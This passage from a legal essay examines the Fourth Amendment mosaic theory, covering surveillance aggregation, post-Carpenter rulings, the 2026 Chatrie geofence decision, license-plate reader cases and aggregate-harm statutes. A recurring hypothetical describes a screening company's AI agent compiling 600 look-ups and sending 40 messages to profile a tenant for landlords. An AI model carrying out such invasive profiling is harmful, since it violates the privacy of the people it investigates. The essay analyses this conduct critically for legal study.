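The result seems right, but police with forty cameras could not work out from it what to do. Fairbanks points out a worse problem. An officer who types in a plate number does not know whether the database holds no photographs of the car or several hundred. If the need for a warrant depends on how many there are, the officer can find out whether one is needed only by running the query.

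### Adding up different methods

The investigators in *Jones* tracked the Jeep, followed the suspects in person, collected phone location records and put a camera outside the nightclub. Kerr asks how a court with a seven-day limit should treat six days of GPS tracking, three days of phone records and one day of watching from a car. The court might add these up to ten days, or count only the six days of the longest method. A day of precise GPS data also reveals more than a day of rough phone data, so a court might need a way to convert between them.

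A version of this dispute arose in Baltimore in 2020, when the police began testing planes that photographed most of the city for up to twelve hours a day. The police kept the images, in which each person outdoors appeared as a dot, for 45 days. Local activists sued and lost at first. The trial judge reasoned that the planes did not fly at night, so the police could not follow anyone continuously across days. The activists replied on appeal that the police could fill the gaps with street cameras and license-plate readers. As Fairbanks recounts, two of the three appeal judges refused to consider the combination because *Carpenter* had not restricted conventional tools such as security cameras. Chief Judge Gregory dissented, arguing that a dot's routine over 45 days would often be enough to identify the person.

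In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reheard the case and adopted Gregory's view by eight votes to seven. It held that using the images was a search because they let the police reconstruct people's movements over many days despite the gaps. The court also considered what officers could work out by combining the images with other information.

The decision convincingly answers the objection about gaps in tracking, since police can easily resume tracking a person in the morning if that person returns to the same address every evening. The activists had challenged the whole programme, so the court could consider what the stored images made possible without measuring how much the police had learned about any one resident. A defendant who objects to a particular mixture of surveillance methods would still need a way to weigh them against one another and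 add them up, which the decision does not provide.

### Adding up different authorities

In another of Kerr's examples, state police track a suspect for five days, and federal agents then track the same suspect for five more. If the limit is seven days, neither agency has reached it alone. The agencies may not know about each other's tracking, and it seems harsh to say that the federal agents broke the law because of something the state police did. But if courts never combine investigations, agencies can divide the work and avoid the limit.

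Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had addressed the problem in 2005. Investigators suspected a man of taking part in bombings by a left-wing extremist group. They put a GPS receiver in an accomplice's car while also watching the suspect, filming the entrance to his home and monitoring telephone calls. The court upheld the tracking but warned that measures acceptable separately can be excessive together, and that total surveillance capable of producing a full profile of someone's personality would be unconstitutional. It made the public prosecutor responsible for knowing about every measure against a person. Investigators had to record each measure in the file, and prosecutors had to use shared registers and consult one another so that authorities knew of each other's work.

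The German solution removes the unfairness in Kerr's example, because ignorance of the other investigation becomes a failure to check. It does not define how much surveillance is too much. It also suits a country where prosecutors direct criminal investigations, and no American official directs the investigations of both state and federal police. A single company can adopt the solution much more easily, since it already controls everything its own agents do.

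### Whether a warrant can cover a mosaic

Once a court decides that a search occurred, it must decide what would have made the search reasonable. Police ordinarily need a warrant to search a home but only probable cause to search a car. Courts had no rule for a "search" of public space, because watching people in public had not counted as a search. Kerr suggests that courts might require stronger grounds as the surveillance continues.

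Requiring probable cause also raises the question of what the police must show they will probably find. In 2011 federal investigators in Maryland asked for a warrant to locate a fugitive using phone and GPS data. They had shown that he was wanted for a federal crime and that tracking would help to find him. The magistrate judge refused, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment required grounds to believe that the location itself was evidence of a crime, and that a fugitive's location was not.

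The Amendment also requires a warrant to describe "the place to be searched". A mosaic covers wherever the suspect goes, and Kerr asks whether the place is then the whole world. In practice this has been less of an obstacle than it sounds, at least when police use a single source of data. The warrant in *Jones* was for one vehicle. Under *Carpenter*, police generally need a warrant for phone location records, and that warrant can name an account and a range of dates. An investigation that draws on whatever sources turn out to be useful is harder to describe beforehand, and the requirement exists to prevent that sort of open-ended rummaging.

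Chief Judge Dillard of Georgia's Court of Appeals had simple advice for police facing this uncertainty, which was to "get a warrant", and Fairbanks quotes it with some sympathy. The advice works once the police have good evidence. Early in an investigation they often do not, and observing people in public is one way they get it. A company has no equivalent, because no judge will approve its look-ups in advance.

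### What to suppress, and who may complain

The usual remedy for an unlawful search is the exclusionary rule, which keeps the resulting evidence out of a trial. Suppose again that the limit is seven days, and the police track a suspect for ten. On the second day, they see the suspect commit a crime. A court could exclude all ten days of data, or only the last three. The day-two observation was lawful at the time, and the police would have had it even if they had stopped after seven days. But if all ten days count as a single search, that observation is part of the unlawful search.

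Kerr uses a real prosecution to ask who may object to surveillance under the mosaic theory. Three people running a heroin business shared three cars, and investigators put a tracker on each car. They monitored one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. Under existing law, defendants can object only to violations of their own rights. Perhaps all three could object to the combined surveillance, or perhaps each would have to show that the police had recorded enough of their own driving.

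The Massachusetts court has settled that the length of a search depends on the data the police received, not the part that prosecutors later use at trial. Otherwise prosecutors could collect a year of records, use only one afternoon of them at trial and claim that the search was short.

Kerr predicts that a vague rule may also leave defendants with no remedy, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith, and an officer who could not have known where the line fell is hard to blame for crossing it. The figures in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson 2021) are weak evidence for this prediction. Of 399 decisions that applied *Carpenter* in substance to an alleged search, 144 were decided on good faith without settling whether there had been a search. Most of those 144 concerned police who had obtained phone location records without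 a warrant, often before *Carpenter* forbade it. They show the effect of a change in the law, and would probably have come out the same way if the Supreme Court had announced a perfectly clear rule.

### How lower courts have coped since *Carpenter*

The good-faith figures come from Tokson's study of all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* up to March 2021. Of these, 217 gave a definite answer on whether the police had conducted a search. Courts mentioned the amount of data in 116 decisions, more than any other factor, and it was strongly correlated with the outcome. They mentioned how revealing the data was in 93. Tokson found almost no open criticism of *Carpenter* and concluded that it "appears to be workable in the lower courts".

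Few of these judges said they were applying a mosaic theory. By March 2021, Wilson could find only about fifteen Fourth Amendment decisions since *Carpenter* that used the word "mosaic". In an earlier count, Tokson looked at 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to reach a new conclusion about a search. The court considered the amount of data in 71 of them, and no court in the other 68 rejected it as a factor.

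Fairbanks read many of the same cases and called the law "a mess", which is compatible with Tokson's figures. Those figures show that judges are willing to consider quantity and that more data makes them more likely to find a search, but not that two judges would draw the line in the same place. The following rulings, all from the surveys by Fairbanks and Wilson, depended at least partly on quantity.

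| Court | What the police obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, highest court | More than six hours of stored phone locations | Yes |
| New York, trial court in the Bronx | Two days of stored phone locations | No |
| South Carolina, appeals court | Five days of stored phone locations | Yes |
| Texas, highest criminal court | Under three hours of live phone tracking | No |
| Indiana, appeals court | About six hours of GPS tracking | No |
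| Illinois, federal trial court | A month or more of GPS tracking | Yes |

Apart from Massachusetts, these rulings are consistent with a line somewhere between two and five days. They are more orderly than the word "mess" suggests, but a detective with three days of records in a state that has no ruling still can't tell which side of the line those records fall on.

Disagreement is sharper over whether to count at all. Fairbanks lists ten decisions on phone tracking in which courts declined to apply the mosaic theory, and all ten found a search. Washington's Supreme Court, for instance, saw no rational point at which to draw a line, so it protected live phone location from the first moment. A second list contains ten decisions on cameras, mostly ones police had fixed to utility poles to film a suspect's home. Those courts also declined to apply the theory, but none found a search, even in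 a case where police had filmed a house for eight months.

The length of the filming does not explain how courts have decided the camera cases. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that filming a home for about eighteen months was not a search, and two months later Colorado's Supreme Court held that three months was. In 2022 the six judges of the full federal appeals court in Boston split evenly on whether eight months of filming was a search.

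### Judging the tool instead of the episode

The ten phone decisions and ten camera decisions show how Kerr's preferred alternative works in practice. Kerr would have courts decide that a technique is always a search or never one, and leave the rest to legislatures. His model is *Katz*, where the Court did not distinguish between short and long eavesdropping on a phone booth. Such rules are easy to follow. The drawback is that police need a warrant for one phone signal but not for months of filming someone's front door, and a court that dislikes this result can only reclassify the whole technique.

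In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy*, Gray and Citron propose a way to regulate tools capable of indiscriminate surveillance, as their *A Shattered Looking Glass* recommends. As Wilson summarises it, a court would consider what a tool can do, the scale on which it can work and what it costs to use, and would treat any use of such a tool as a search. Courts would then not need to solve most of the grouping puzzles, and the officer at the license-plate database would know before typing anything whether the query was a search.

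Judging a surveillance system as a whole would still leave uncertainty, because a court would first have to define the system. In *McCarthy*, it would have to decide whether to judge four cameras on two bridges or license-plate readers in general, and the answer might change each time a town bought more cameras. But a court would have to settle that once for each system, whereas a mosaic test requires a new decision for each suspect.

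Wilson prefers a compromise. Wilson reads *Carpenter* as requiring courts to ask first whether a type of data could reveal the intimate details of a life if the police gathered enough of it, and only then whether the police gathered enough in the particular case. Courts can answer the first question for a whole type of data, but the second again requires them to decide how much is too much. Wilson concedes that the decisions as a whole demonstrate "the incoherence of the mosaic theory as a reasoning tool".

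### One unit of 600 look-ups or three of 200

The screening company's agent raises the grouping questions in a form that no police case quite matches. If a rule allowed 300 look-ups about one person in a month, the company's 600 would have broken it if counted together, but complied if counted separately for each of the three landlords, at 200 each. If the rule instead allowed 25 a day, the agent would never have reached the limit, because it made 20 a day.

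Counting all 600 results seems right here. The three landlords resemble Kerr's state and federal investigators, but one company did all the work and had all the logs, so it cannot claim that it didn't know the total. The agent also wrote a single profile, which caused the harm. If it had kept three separate files and written three reports, 200 results would be a fair measure of what each landlord had learned. But the company would still have held all 600, and a rule that ignored this would let it investigate anyone as deeply as it liked by finding more clients.

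The company learned nothing by sending the 40 messages, so they do not belong in this unit, and a total of 640 would combine two things that have no common measure. If she had replied and the agent had used her answers, those answers would belong with the look-ups. The messages need their own unit, with a limit based on how much pestering a person should have to tolerate.

### Which objections are fatal

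Many of Kerr's puzzles only require someone to state a rule. There are several tolerable answers to whether an hour a day counts as an hour or a day, when old observations expire, whether two agencies share one limit, and whether exclusion covers ten days or three. People can live with an arbitrary answer if they know it in advance. Judges are badly placed to set such a rule, because they must justify the number they choose and can usually address only the case before them, but Massachusetts shows that a court can do it.

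The fear that courts would rule on surveillance technologies only after they were obsolete has turned out to be half right. The investigators in *Jones* collected four months of phone location records in the mid-2000s, and the Supreme Court did not rule on such records until *Carpenter* in 2018. The ruling was slow, but it still mattered because police were still using the records. Kerr also worried that constitutional protection would discourage legislatures from acting. His evidence, which he admits is sparse, was a few location-tracking bills that had stalled after *Jones*. California legislators were working on limits for license-plate readers in early 2021, well after *Carpenter*.

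The objection about notice is more serious. It defeats any version of the theory in which the need for a warrant depends on what the police learn, because they cannot know that beforehand. But the objection does not apply to a limit on what they request, since an officer in Massachusetts who requests five hours of stored phone records knows beforehand that the request is within the limit.

Nobody has answered the objection about mixed sources. Slobogin's tiers and the six-hour rule measure time, and the court in *McCarthy* considered the density of one kind of camera. Tokson rejects adding up information from every source, and Gray and Citron avoid having to add anything. The mosaic theory fails as a test for judges to apply to investigations that use many kinds of information, such as the one the tenant's agent carried out, because it has no unit for measuring them together. A legislature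 could limit the number of look-ups, and any company could follow that rule, but when the harm comes from combining information, the number of look-ups is a poor guide to how much they reveal.

A rule for companies might work better if it started from Kerr's question about timing. A statute could regulate the writing of a profile or its delivery to a landlord. That would solve most of the grouping problem, because the court would group the look-ups the agent used to write the profile.

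## What American courts do now: phone location data and license-plate readers

Courts have largely settled how much phone tracking amounts to a search. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of a person's stored phone locations. The harder cases now concern license-plate readers, which photograph only what anyone at the roadside could see. Since *Chatrie*, federal judges have ruled both ways on whether using these readers is a search.

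### From 19 phones to three names

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security cameras showed that he had come from beside the church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. The police learned nothing else, so they turned to Google, which then stored a record called Location History for more than 500 million users who had switched it on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor the phone was on.

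The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. This one covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, and it had three steps. Google first supplied the movements, without names, of the 19 phones that were inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, both inside and outside the circle. The police then picked three, and Google named their owners. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

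The warrant gave the police very little guidance on how to choose among the users. Justice Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the police first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Three of the nine phones they chose had travelled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

The trial judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit then held that there had been no search, and the full court split seven to seven on that question. In the Supreme Court, Justice Kagan wrote for five justices that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

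The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful. The Fourth Circuit must ask whether, at each of the three steps, the police had probable cause and the warrant was specific enough. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps failed. The Fourth Circuit may also reconsider its good-faith ruling. If it reaches the same answer as before, Chatrie's conviction will stand even though he won his argument at the Supreme Court.

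### Why the Court would not count hours

*Carpenter* had left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of phone locations without a warrant. The government argued that two hours was short enough because such a brief record reveals little about a person's life. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, does not show why the person went.

Kagan answered that a short record can reveal a great deal when the police choose which hours to look at. An officer with a GPS tracker has to wait to see where the car goes, while one with access to Location History can start from a clinic, a gun show or a political rally and find out who was there.

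Kagan also argued more broadly that Fourth Amendment protection has never required a large intrusion. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house, and in *Katz* the agents had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Whether something is a search also can't depend on what the police find, since they need to know before they start. The government's lawyer had conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this reply undermined the government's argument, because the police could not have known where he went until they had the data.

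The comparison with a front door works only if a phone's location is more like the inside of a house than a car on a public road. The Supreme Court found that it is, based on the database that the two hours of data came from. Location History commonly recorded about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and it tracked people into private buildings. It covered everyone who used it, suspect or not, and police could search it for past movements. Users also consulted it like a diary, to remember a restaurant or the date they visited a friend. Kagan reasoned that taking only two hours of data does little to limit police power when police can choose any two hours from such a record.

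She also rejected the government's argument that users had given up their privacy by sharing the data with Google. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often the service would record their location, or that the police might obtain the data.

In a footnote, Kagan considered how courts would administer a rule that exempted some amount of data from Fourth Amendment scrutiny. They would have to decide whether the limit was two hours, six hours, a day or six days, and how often it reset. With a six-hour limit, an officer might request the data from 6 a.m. to noon, and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. If state and federal investigators were both working on the same crime, perhaps each would get six hours.

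### One objection with two opposite uses

Kerr published nearly the same puzzles in 2012. He used them to argue that courts should not protect a collection of observations when none of them is a search, whereas the Court used them to protect every observation, so that no one would need to count them. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government in the case.

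Both uses are logically sound, because a court that refuses to count can protect everything or nothing. Since the difficulty of counting doesn't favor either choice, the court needs another reason to protect a single piece of data. In *Chatrie*, that reason was the nature of phone location records.

The result is much easier to follow than a limit in days, because an officer who wants stored phone locations now normally needs a warrant, whatever the period. The six hours that Massachusetts allowed its police without a warrant cannot survive as a general rule, since state courts can't give people less protection than the federal Constitution does. The Bronx judge who held that obtaining two days of stored locations was not a search would also have to decide differently today.

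But the Court could do this only because it was willing to treat two hours of phone locations, taken alone, as private. After *Chatrie*, phone tracking is in effect no longer an aggregate harm. A judge who faces a true aggregate harm cannot do the same without declaring some innocent act wrongful.

### Gorsuch's property test and Alito's dissent

Gorsuch would have asked whether the location record belonged to Chatrie, because the Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which he reads as covering most personal property. He would have used this test instead of asking what privacy people can reasonably expect, which he thinks judges decide by instinct. Google described the record in its terms as the user's information. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia's computer crime law classes data as property. Gorsuch thought that storing the record with Google did not change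 who owned it, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car. On this view, the police conducted a search when they made Google go through the record, and again when they examined the results themselves.

A property test also avoids counting, because an owner's rights do not depend on how many days of data the police collect. Its weakness is that much revealing information about a person belongs to someone else. For example, a driver has no obvious claim to own a police photograph of their car on the street.

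Gorsuch also asked the majority why an hour or two of digital tracking invades privacy when an officer could lawfully tail the same person for just as long. Kagan's best reply is that an officer has to decide beforehand to follow someone and can't go back to tail him through an afternoon that is already over. An officer in a car also can't follow him upstairs.

In dissent, Alito defended the line between short and long tracking that he had proposed in *Jones*. He thought two hours was "surely" too short to provide a full record of anyone's life. The circle surrounded a credit union, which is a public place, and Chatrie had chosen to use a service that most Google account holders did not use. Barrett, who did not dispute *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.

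Alito accepted that counting hours raises awkward questions, but argued that the majority had only replaced them with others. Under *Miller*, the police still need no warrant for bank records, which can show which church people give money to and which doctors they pay. He asked how courts would now treat records of a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, which may reveal as much as a map of their movements.

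The objection is a good one, but deciding which kinds of data are protected is less troublesome than deciding how many hours of tracking are too many. A court can decide once whether phone locations are protected, and every officer can then follow the ruling. Unless it picked a number, it would have to decide how many hours are too many in case after case. Alito does show that the Court has protected one revealing kind of data without explaining how to recognise others.

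He also called the opinion advisory, because it left intact the good-faith ruling that supported the judgment against Chatrie. Another reason not to take the case, he said, was that the technique was already obsolete. Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025, and Google says it can no longer answer such warrants. But the holding also covers the records that phone carriers keep.

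### Whether *Chatrie* ends the mosaic theory

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may bring about "the practical end" of the mosaic theory. This seems right for stored phone locations. The police need a warrant for even the first location point, so a defendant no longer has to show that many points together revealed something that no single point did.

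The idea behind the theory has survived, though. Kagan protected a two-hour extract largely because it came from a record of everything, which she compared to a panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate. She was worried about all the data the police could reach, rather than the part they took. Her reasoning is close to Gray and Citron's proposal to judge a surveillance tool by what it is capable of. The theory's central claim therefore now supports a rule that doesn't require courts to count how much data the police took.

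Courts still use the counting version wherever a single observation is plainly public, as with license-plate readers. The law requires drivers to display their plates, and *Knotts* still applies to journeys on public roads. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* instead of overruling it, partly because phones go places cars cannot.

### The cameras in Norfolk

The most detailed recent findings about such a system are in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, which Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia decided in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*. Two local drivers had sued the city over its 176 cameras, supplied by the private company Flock Safety. The cameras stood in 75 clusters, mainly at busy junctions, in commercial areas and near motorway ramps. They photographed nearly every car that passed, day and night. Software read the plate and noted the car's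 make, colour and distinguishing features, such as roof racks or bumper stickers. The police could search the results for 21 days.

Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. In an average 21-day period, the system made two or three full plate matches a day for each car. Both cars were among the 5% of vehicles it recorded most often. The police had never looked up either car except for the lawsuit.

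This last fact nearly decided the case. Davis held that the plaintiffs could challenge the taking and storing of photographs but not the searching of the database, because they had no reason to expect that anyone would search it for information about them. The city replied that photographs nobody consults do not track anyone. Davis thought the city would win if he accepted that argument, but he went on to ask what the photographs could reveal if the police did consult them.

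Davis concluded that the cameras could not reveal all, or nearly all, of a driver's movements. Norfolk has more than 1,700 miles of road. On days when the cameras caught a plaintiff's car more than once, the sightings were on average two and a half to three and a half miles apart, with gaps of 45 to 50 minutes. The phone records in *Carpenter* had contained 30 to 50 times as many location points a day. Davis compared the system to laying a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it over the aerial photographs of Baltimore that the Fourth Circuit had considered in 2021. He accepted that a denser network might one day violate the Constitution, but found that Norfolk's did not yet do so.

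The plaintiffs also argued that the police could fill the gaps from other sources, such as doorbell cameras, interviews or an officer outside someone's house. Davis called this the jigsaw theory and rejected it. The Baltimore planes had recorded people's movements almost continuously in daylight, so the police needed other information mainly to identify the person behind each dot. In Norfolk, the police would have to get most of the movements from other sources. Davis reasoned that the more detective work the police must do to reconstruct someone's movements, the less a court can say that the cameras captured them.

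This is a sensible way to decide whether one technology is responsible for a mosaic, but it has an odd consequence for investigations that use many sources. If ten sources each supply a tenth of the picture, then on Davis's reasoning none of them is a search, however complete the final picture may be.

Nearly every court to consider the question had reached the same result as Davis. In March the Fifth Circuit (2026) also held that police had not conducted a search when they used a plate reader to locate the vehicle of a man named Porter. An officer had then found a pistol with a machine-gun conversion switch in the vehicle. Porter took his case to the Supreme Court in July. The Norfolk plaintiffs appealed too, and their case was still pending in early October.

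### Fifty sightings in a month

The first important ruling the other way came on October 1, 2026. In May, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had noticed a car with California plates. He looked it up in Flock's national database, which showed him where cameras had recorded it over the past month. According to the magazine Reason, he gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his grounds, although he had not yet seen a violation and had nothing to investigate. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car, and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

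Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that Hill relied repeatedly on *Chatrie*. She acknowledged that plate readers reveal less than phones do. But she did not think that being visible in public settled the matter by itself, because phones also move through public places in plain view. She was troubled that the police could record everyone's whereabouts "over an extended period of time" and later use the record for any purpose.

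The amounts of data in these cases do not explain the results. The Norfolk figure in the table assumes two or three matches a day over the 21 days that police kept them, and the *Chatrie* figure assumes one reading every two minutes.

| Case | What recorded the locations | Location points for one person or car | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell sites | 12,898 | 127 days | Yes |
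| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Google's Location History | About 60 | Two hours | Yes |
| *Schmidt*, Norfolk (January 2026) | 176 cameras in 75 clusters | 42 to 63 | 21 days | No |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma (October 2026) | Flock's national network of cameras | More than 50 | One month | Yes |

A Norfolk officer who looked up either plaintiff would have found about as many sightings as Alaniz found of Kyle, so the number of sightings alone gave no reason to treat the two cases differently. But Alaniz actually made the query, while nobody had looked up the Norfolk drivers. Alaniz's results also covered several states, and Hill could rely on *Chatrie*, which Davis could not.

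Hill's ruling also brings back the questions that Kagan had avoided. Hill held only that plate queries are searches when they cover an extended period. An Oklahoma deputy who wants three days of sightings cannot tell from that whether to get a warrant, and a deputy who requests three days at a time, week after week, raises the problem of whether the count starts over with each request.

Other judges have not followed her so far. The day after her ruling, a California judge dismissed a suit claiming that San Jose's plate readers violated the state constitution, a result that Reason describes as much more typical. In late November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive.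 In his view, the database gave only snapshots of a car on public roads, and only when the car passed a camera.

Lewis also objected that Hill had speculated about the future by warning that spreading networks could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a whole city. A court should decide on the system in front of it, but Hill's argument did not depend on that prediction. The record already contained a month of one woman's travels across several states, and the question was whether the police could get that information simply by asking for it.

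Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as a sign that warrantless use of the cameras is unconstitutional. That prediction may prove right, but only Hill's ruling, of those described here, went against the police, and it does not bind other courts. A week after Hill's ruling, the Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal, though Flock expected them to. The cameras also face political pressure. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew their plate-reader contracts, and that officers in numerous cases have used the systems to stalk women.

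### Protecting the query

A court could follow *Chatrie* more closely than Hill did and treat any query of stored plate records as a search, however many sightings it returned. Police would then need a warrant to query the archive, but still not to photograph plates on the street. This rule would be easy to follow because nobody would have to guess how many photographs a query would return.

A warrant requirement would seriously hinder ordinary police work. When a witness to a shooting remembers a plate number, the police will want to know at once where the car has been that evening. They would often have probable cause, and courts excuse the lack of a warrant in real emergencies. With a weaker lead, they could not search the plate records. The legal argument for requiring a warrant is also harder to make than it was in *Chatrie*, because a plate archive doesn't record positions inside private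 buildings and has many gaps outside the densest camera networks.

Virginia's legislature has adopted a milder solution. Since July 2025, police there have generally had to delete plate records after 21 days, and they may use them only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or investigating a reasonably suspected crime. They cannot share the data with agencies in other states, and the statute provides for audits. Alaniz's query would have failed the reasonable-suspicion test, since a California plate is not evidence of a crime. The statute would have protected Kyle without a court having to decide how many sightings amount to a search.

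### Data the government buys

*Chatrie* concerned data that the police had compelled a company to hand over. Much of the same information is for sale, and the opinion does not say whether buying it is a search. Its wording could support either answer. In one place Kagan wrote that the police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which does not describe a purchase. Elsewhere she used the verbs "acquire" and "access," which cover buying the records too.

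Her reasons favour the broader reading. An agency that buys the record learns as much about a person's movements as one that serves a warrant for it, and the police can look back through it just as easily. But the government could argue that it may buy what any advertiser may buy. Gorsuch's test might not help the person either. He would find a search when the government enlists a company to go through someone's property, but a broker that had already gathered the data for its own business was not acting for the government.

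Plate readers already blur the distinction between police and private surveillance. Flock is a private contractor, and the Norfolk police could see the output of another 43 cameras in the city owned by third parties. The police did not compel any of these owners to share data, and some volunteered it.

AI analysis widens the gap. *Chatrie* places the search at the moment when the police obtain the data, and does not address what they do with it afterwards. A rule that protects one kind of record also does not prevent anyone from inferring its contents from other kinds. An agency that lawfully holds card payments, purchases and browsing records could have an AI system work out from them where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, without using any phone location records. Alito observed that one company may now provide a customer's phone plan, maps, payments and shopping, and has good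 commercial reasons to combine the data.

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in open dispute over domestic surveillance. A supplier can refuse to let its models be used for this, but its refusal binds only its own customers, and an agency can look for another supplier. No ruling described here decides whether the Fourth Amendment limits the analysis itself.

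The tenant's case shows the limits of the approach in *Chatrie*. A legislature following that approach would choose one kind of look-up and require permission for it. This would work if the screening company's agent had bought her phone locations, because a single such purchase is intrusive enough to regulate. But the agent used public sources, and the same rule for any one of them could mean that a landlord needed permission to read the local newspaper. Davis's reasoning about the jigsaw would not help her either, since no single source supplied most of the profile. To cover what the company did, the law has to judge the 600 look-ups together.

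## Using rules that already judge a course of conduct as a whole

Outside the Fourth Amendment, American law often judges acts together. An employee can sue over years of insults, and a prosecutor can charge a stalker over visits and letters that were each legal. These rules work because they resolve, at least roughly, the questions Kerr raised about the mosaic theory. Each rule has a unit of assessment (the set of acts a court treats as one), a way to decide how far back to count, a threshold, and usually a mental element (what the defendant must have known or intended). When software carried out the acts, the mental element is the hardest of these to apply.

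### One recent act can keep a whole claim alive

Amtrak, the American passenger railway, hired Abner Morgan, a Black man, as an electrician's helper in 1990 and fired him in 1995. He complained that managers had disciplined him more harshly than others because of his race, and other employees described racial jokes and epithets. Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, required him to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 300 days of the discrimination, but much of what he described had happened earlier than that.

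In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court applied a 300-day time limit differently to two kinds of complaint. Firing someone or refusing a promotion happens on a particular day, so each decision starts its own 300-day clock. Morgan could no longer sue over the older decisions, even if they were related to recent ones. But a hostile work environment builds up over days or years, and a single act of harassment may not be enough to sue over. The Court held that all the acts making up such an environment are one unlawful practice, so Morgan could sue over all of them if at least one fell within the 300 days.

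Justice Thomas gave the example of an employee who is harassed on days 1 to 100 and then not again until day 401. If the last act is related to the earlier ones, the employee can still recover for all of them. Under *Morgan*, old acts count as long as they are linked to something recent, which is a much clearer rule than the police cases offer on when old observations stop counting. In Morgan's own case, the appeals court had found a link because the incidents were of the same type, happened fairly often and involved the same managers. An unrelated act on day 401 would not make the earlier ones count, and the employer may also break the link by stepping in. A court can reject the claim if the employee delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the employer.

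The threshold for unlawful harassment is an open standard. Courts consider "all the circumstances", including how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the employee's work. The harassment must be discriminatory, but the employee doesn't have to prove that anyone planned the conduct as a whole.

Justice O'Connor and three other justices dissented on this part of the decision. O'Connor agreed that a hostile environment is cumulative, but thought that each day of it could count as a separate occurrence, so that claims over old days would expire while claims over recent ones survived. Otherwise an employee could put up with ten years of harassment and then sue over all of it, after witnesses had left and memories had faded. O'Connor pointed out that antitrust and racketeering law already take this approach. In those fields,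 a new act within the time limit lets the victim recover for the harm that act caused, but does not revive claims over older acts.

Her concern about stale evidence is reasonable, but her solution could defeat the claim of a worker whose harassers act only every few months. There might be no 300-day period with enough harassment to sue over, even if the harassment as a whole was serious enough.

As a compromise, Amtrak had proposed counting older acts only if the employee could not reasonably have recognised them as discrimination until later events made it clear. That description fits victims of aggregate harm fairly well. The Court rejected the proposal because the statute does not separate the individual acts from the whole. The proposal would also have required judges to decide when each victim should have understood what was happening.

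### Two acts with one purpose

Federal stalking law defines a course of conduct as "2 or more acts, evidencing a continuity of purpose", according to FindLaw. The definition sets no time limit and does not require the acts to be of the same type.

The threshold can be this low because the other parts of the offence are demanding. The defendant must have intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those ends. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be the kind that would cause substantial emotional distress. Posting a letter to a former wife and later parking outside her office are each legal, but a man who does both to frighten her may have committed a crime if she reasonably fears for her life.

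The defendant's purpose links the acts into one course of conduct and makes them wrongful. A prosecutor therefore doesn't need to work out how many letters equal one visit, the kind of calculation that defeated the mosaic theory. But this approach doesn't work when the acts have no bad purpose, however many there are.

### Seven calls in seven days

Debt collectors have a legitimate reason to call people, so the law has to allow some calls while preventing excessive calling. Regulation F, a rule of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, does this with a numerical threshold for calls and an intent requirement. NAFCU's *Debt Collection Rule and Call Limits* explains that the general rule forbids collectors to call repeatedly or continuously "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass".

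Intent is hard to prove, but the rule makes this easier with two presumptions, described by ACA International, a trade association for collectors. A collector is presumed to comply if it calls a person about a debt no more than seven times in seven consecutive days and does not call within seven days after a phone conversation about that debt. A collector that exceeds either limit is presumed to break the rule. insideARM's *CFPB Releases Reg F Guidance* stresses that neither limit is a cap. A collector may be able to justify an eighth call, and a person who receives seven calls in one afternoon can still try to show that the collector meant to harass them.

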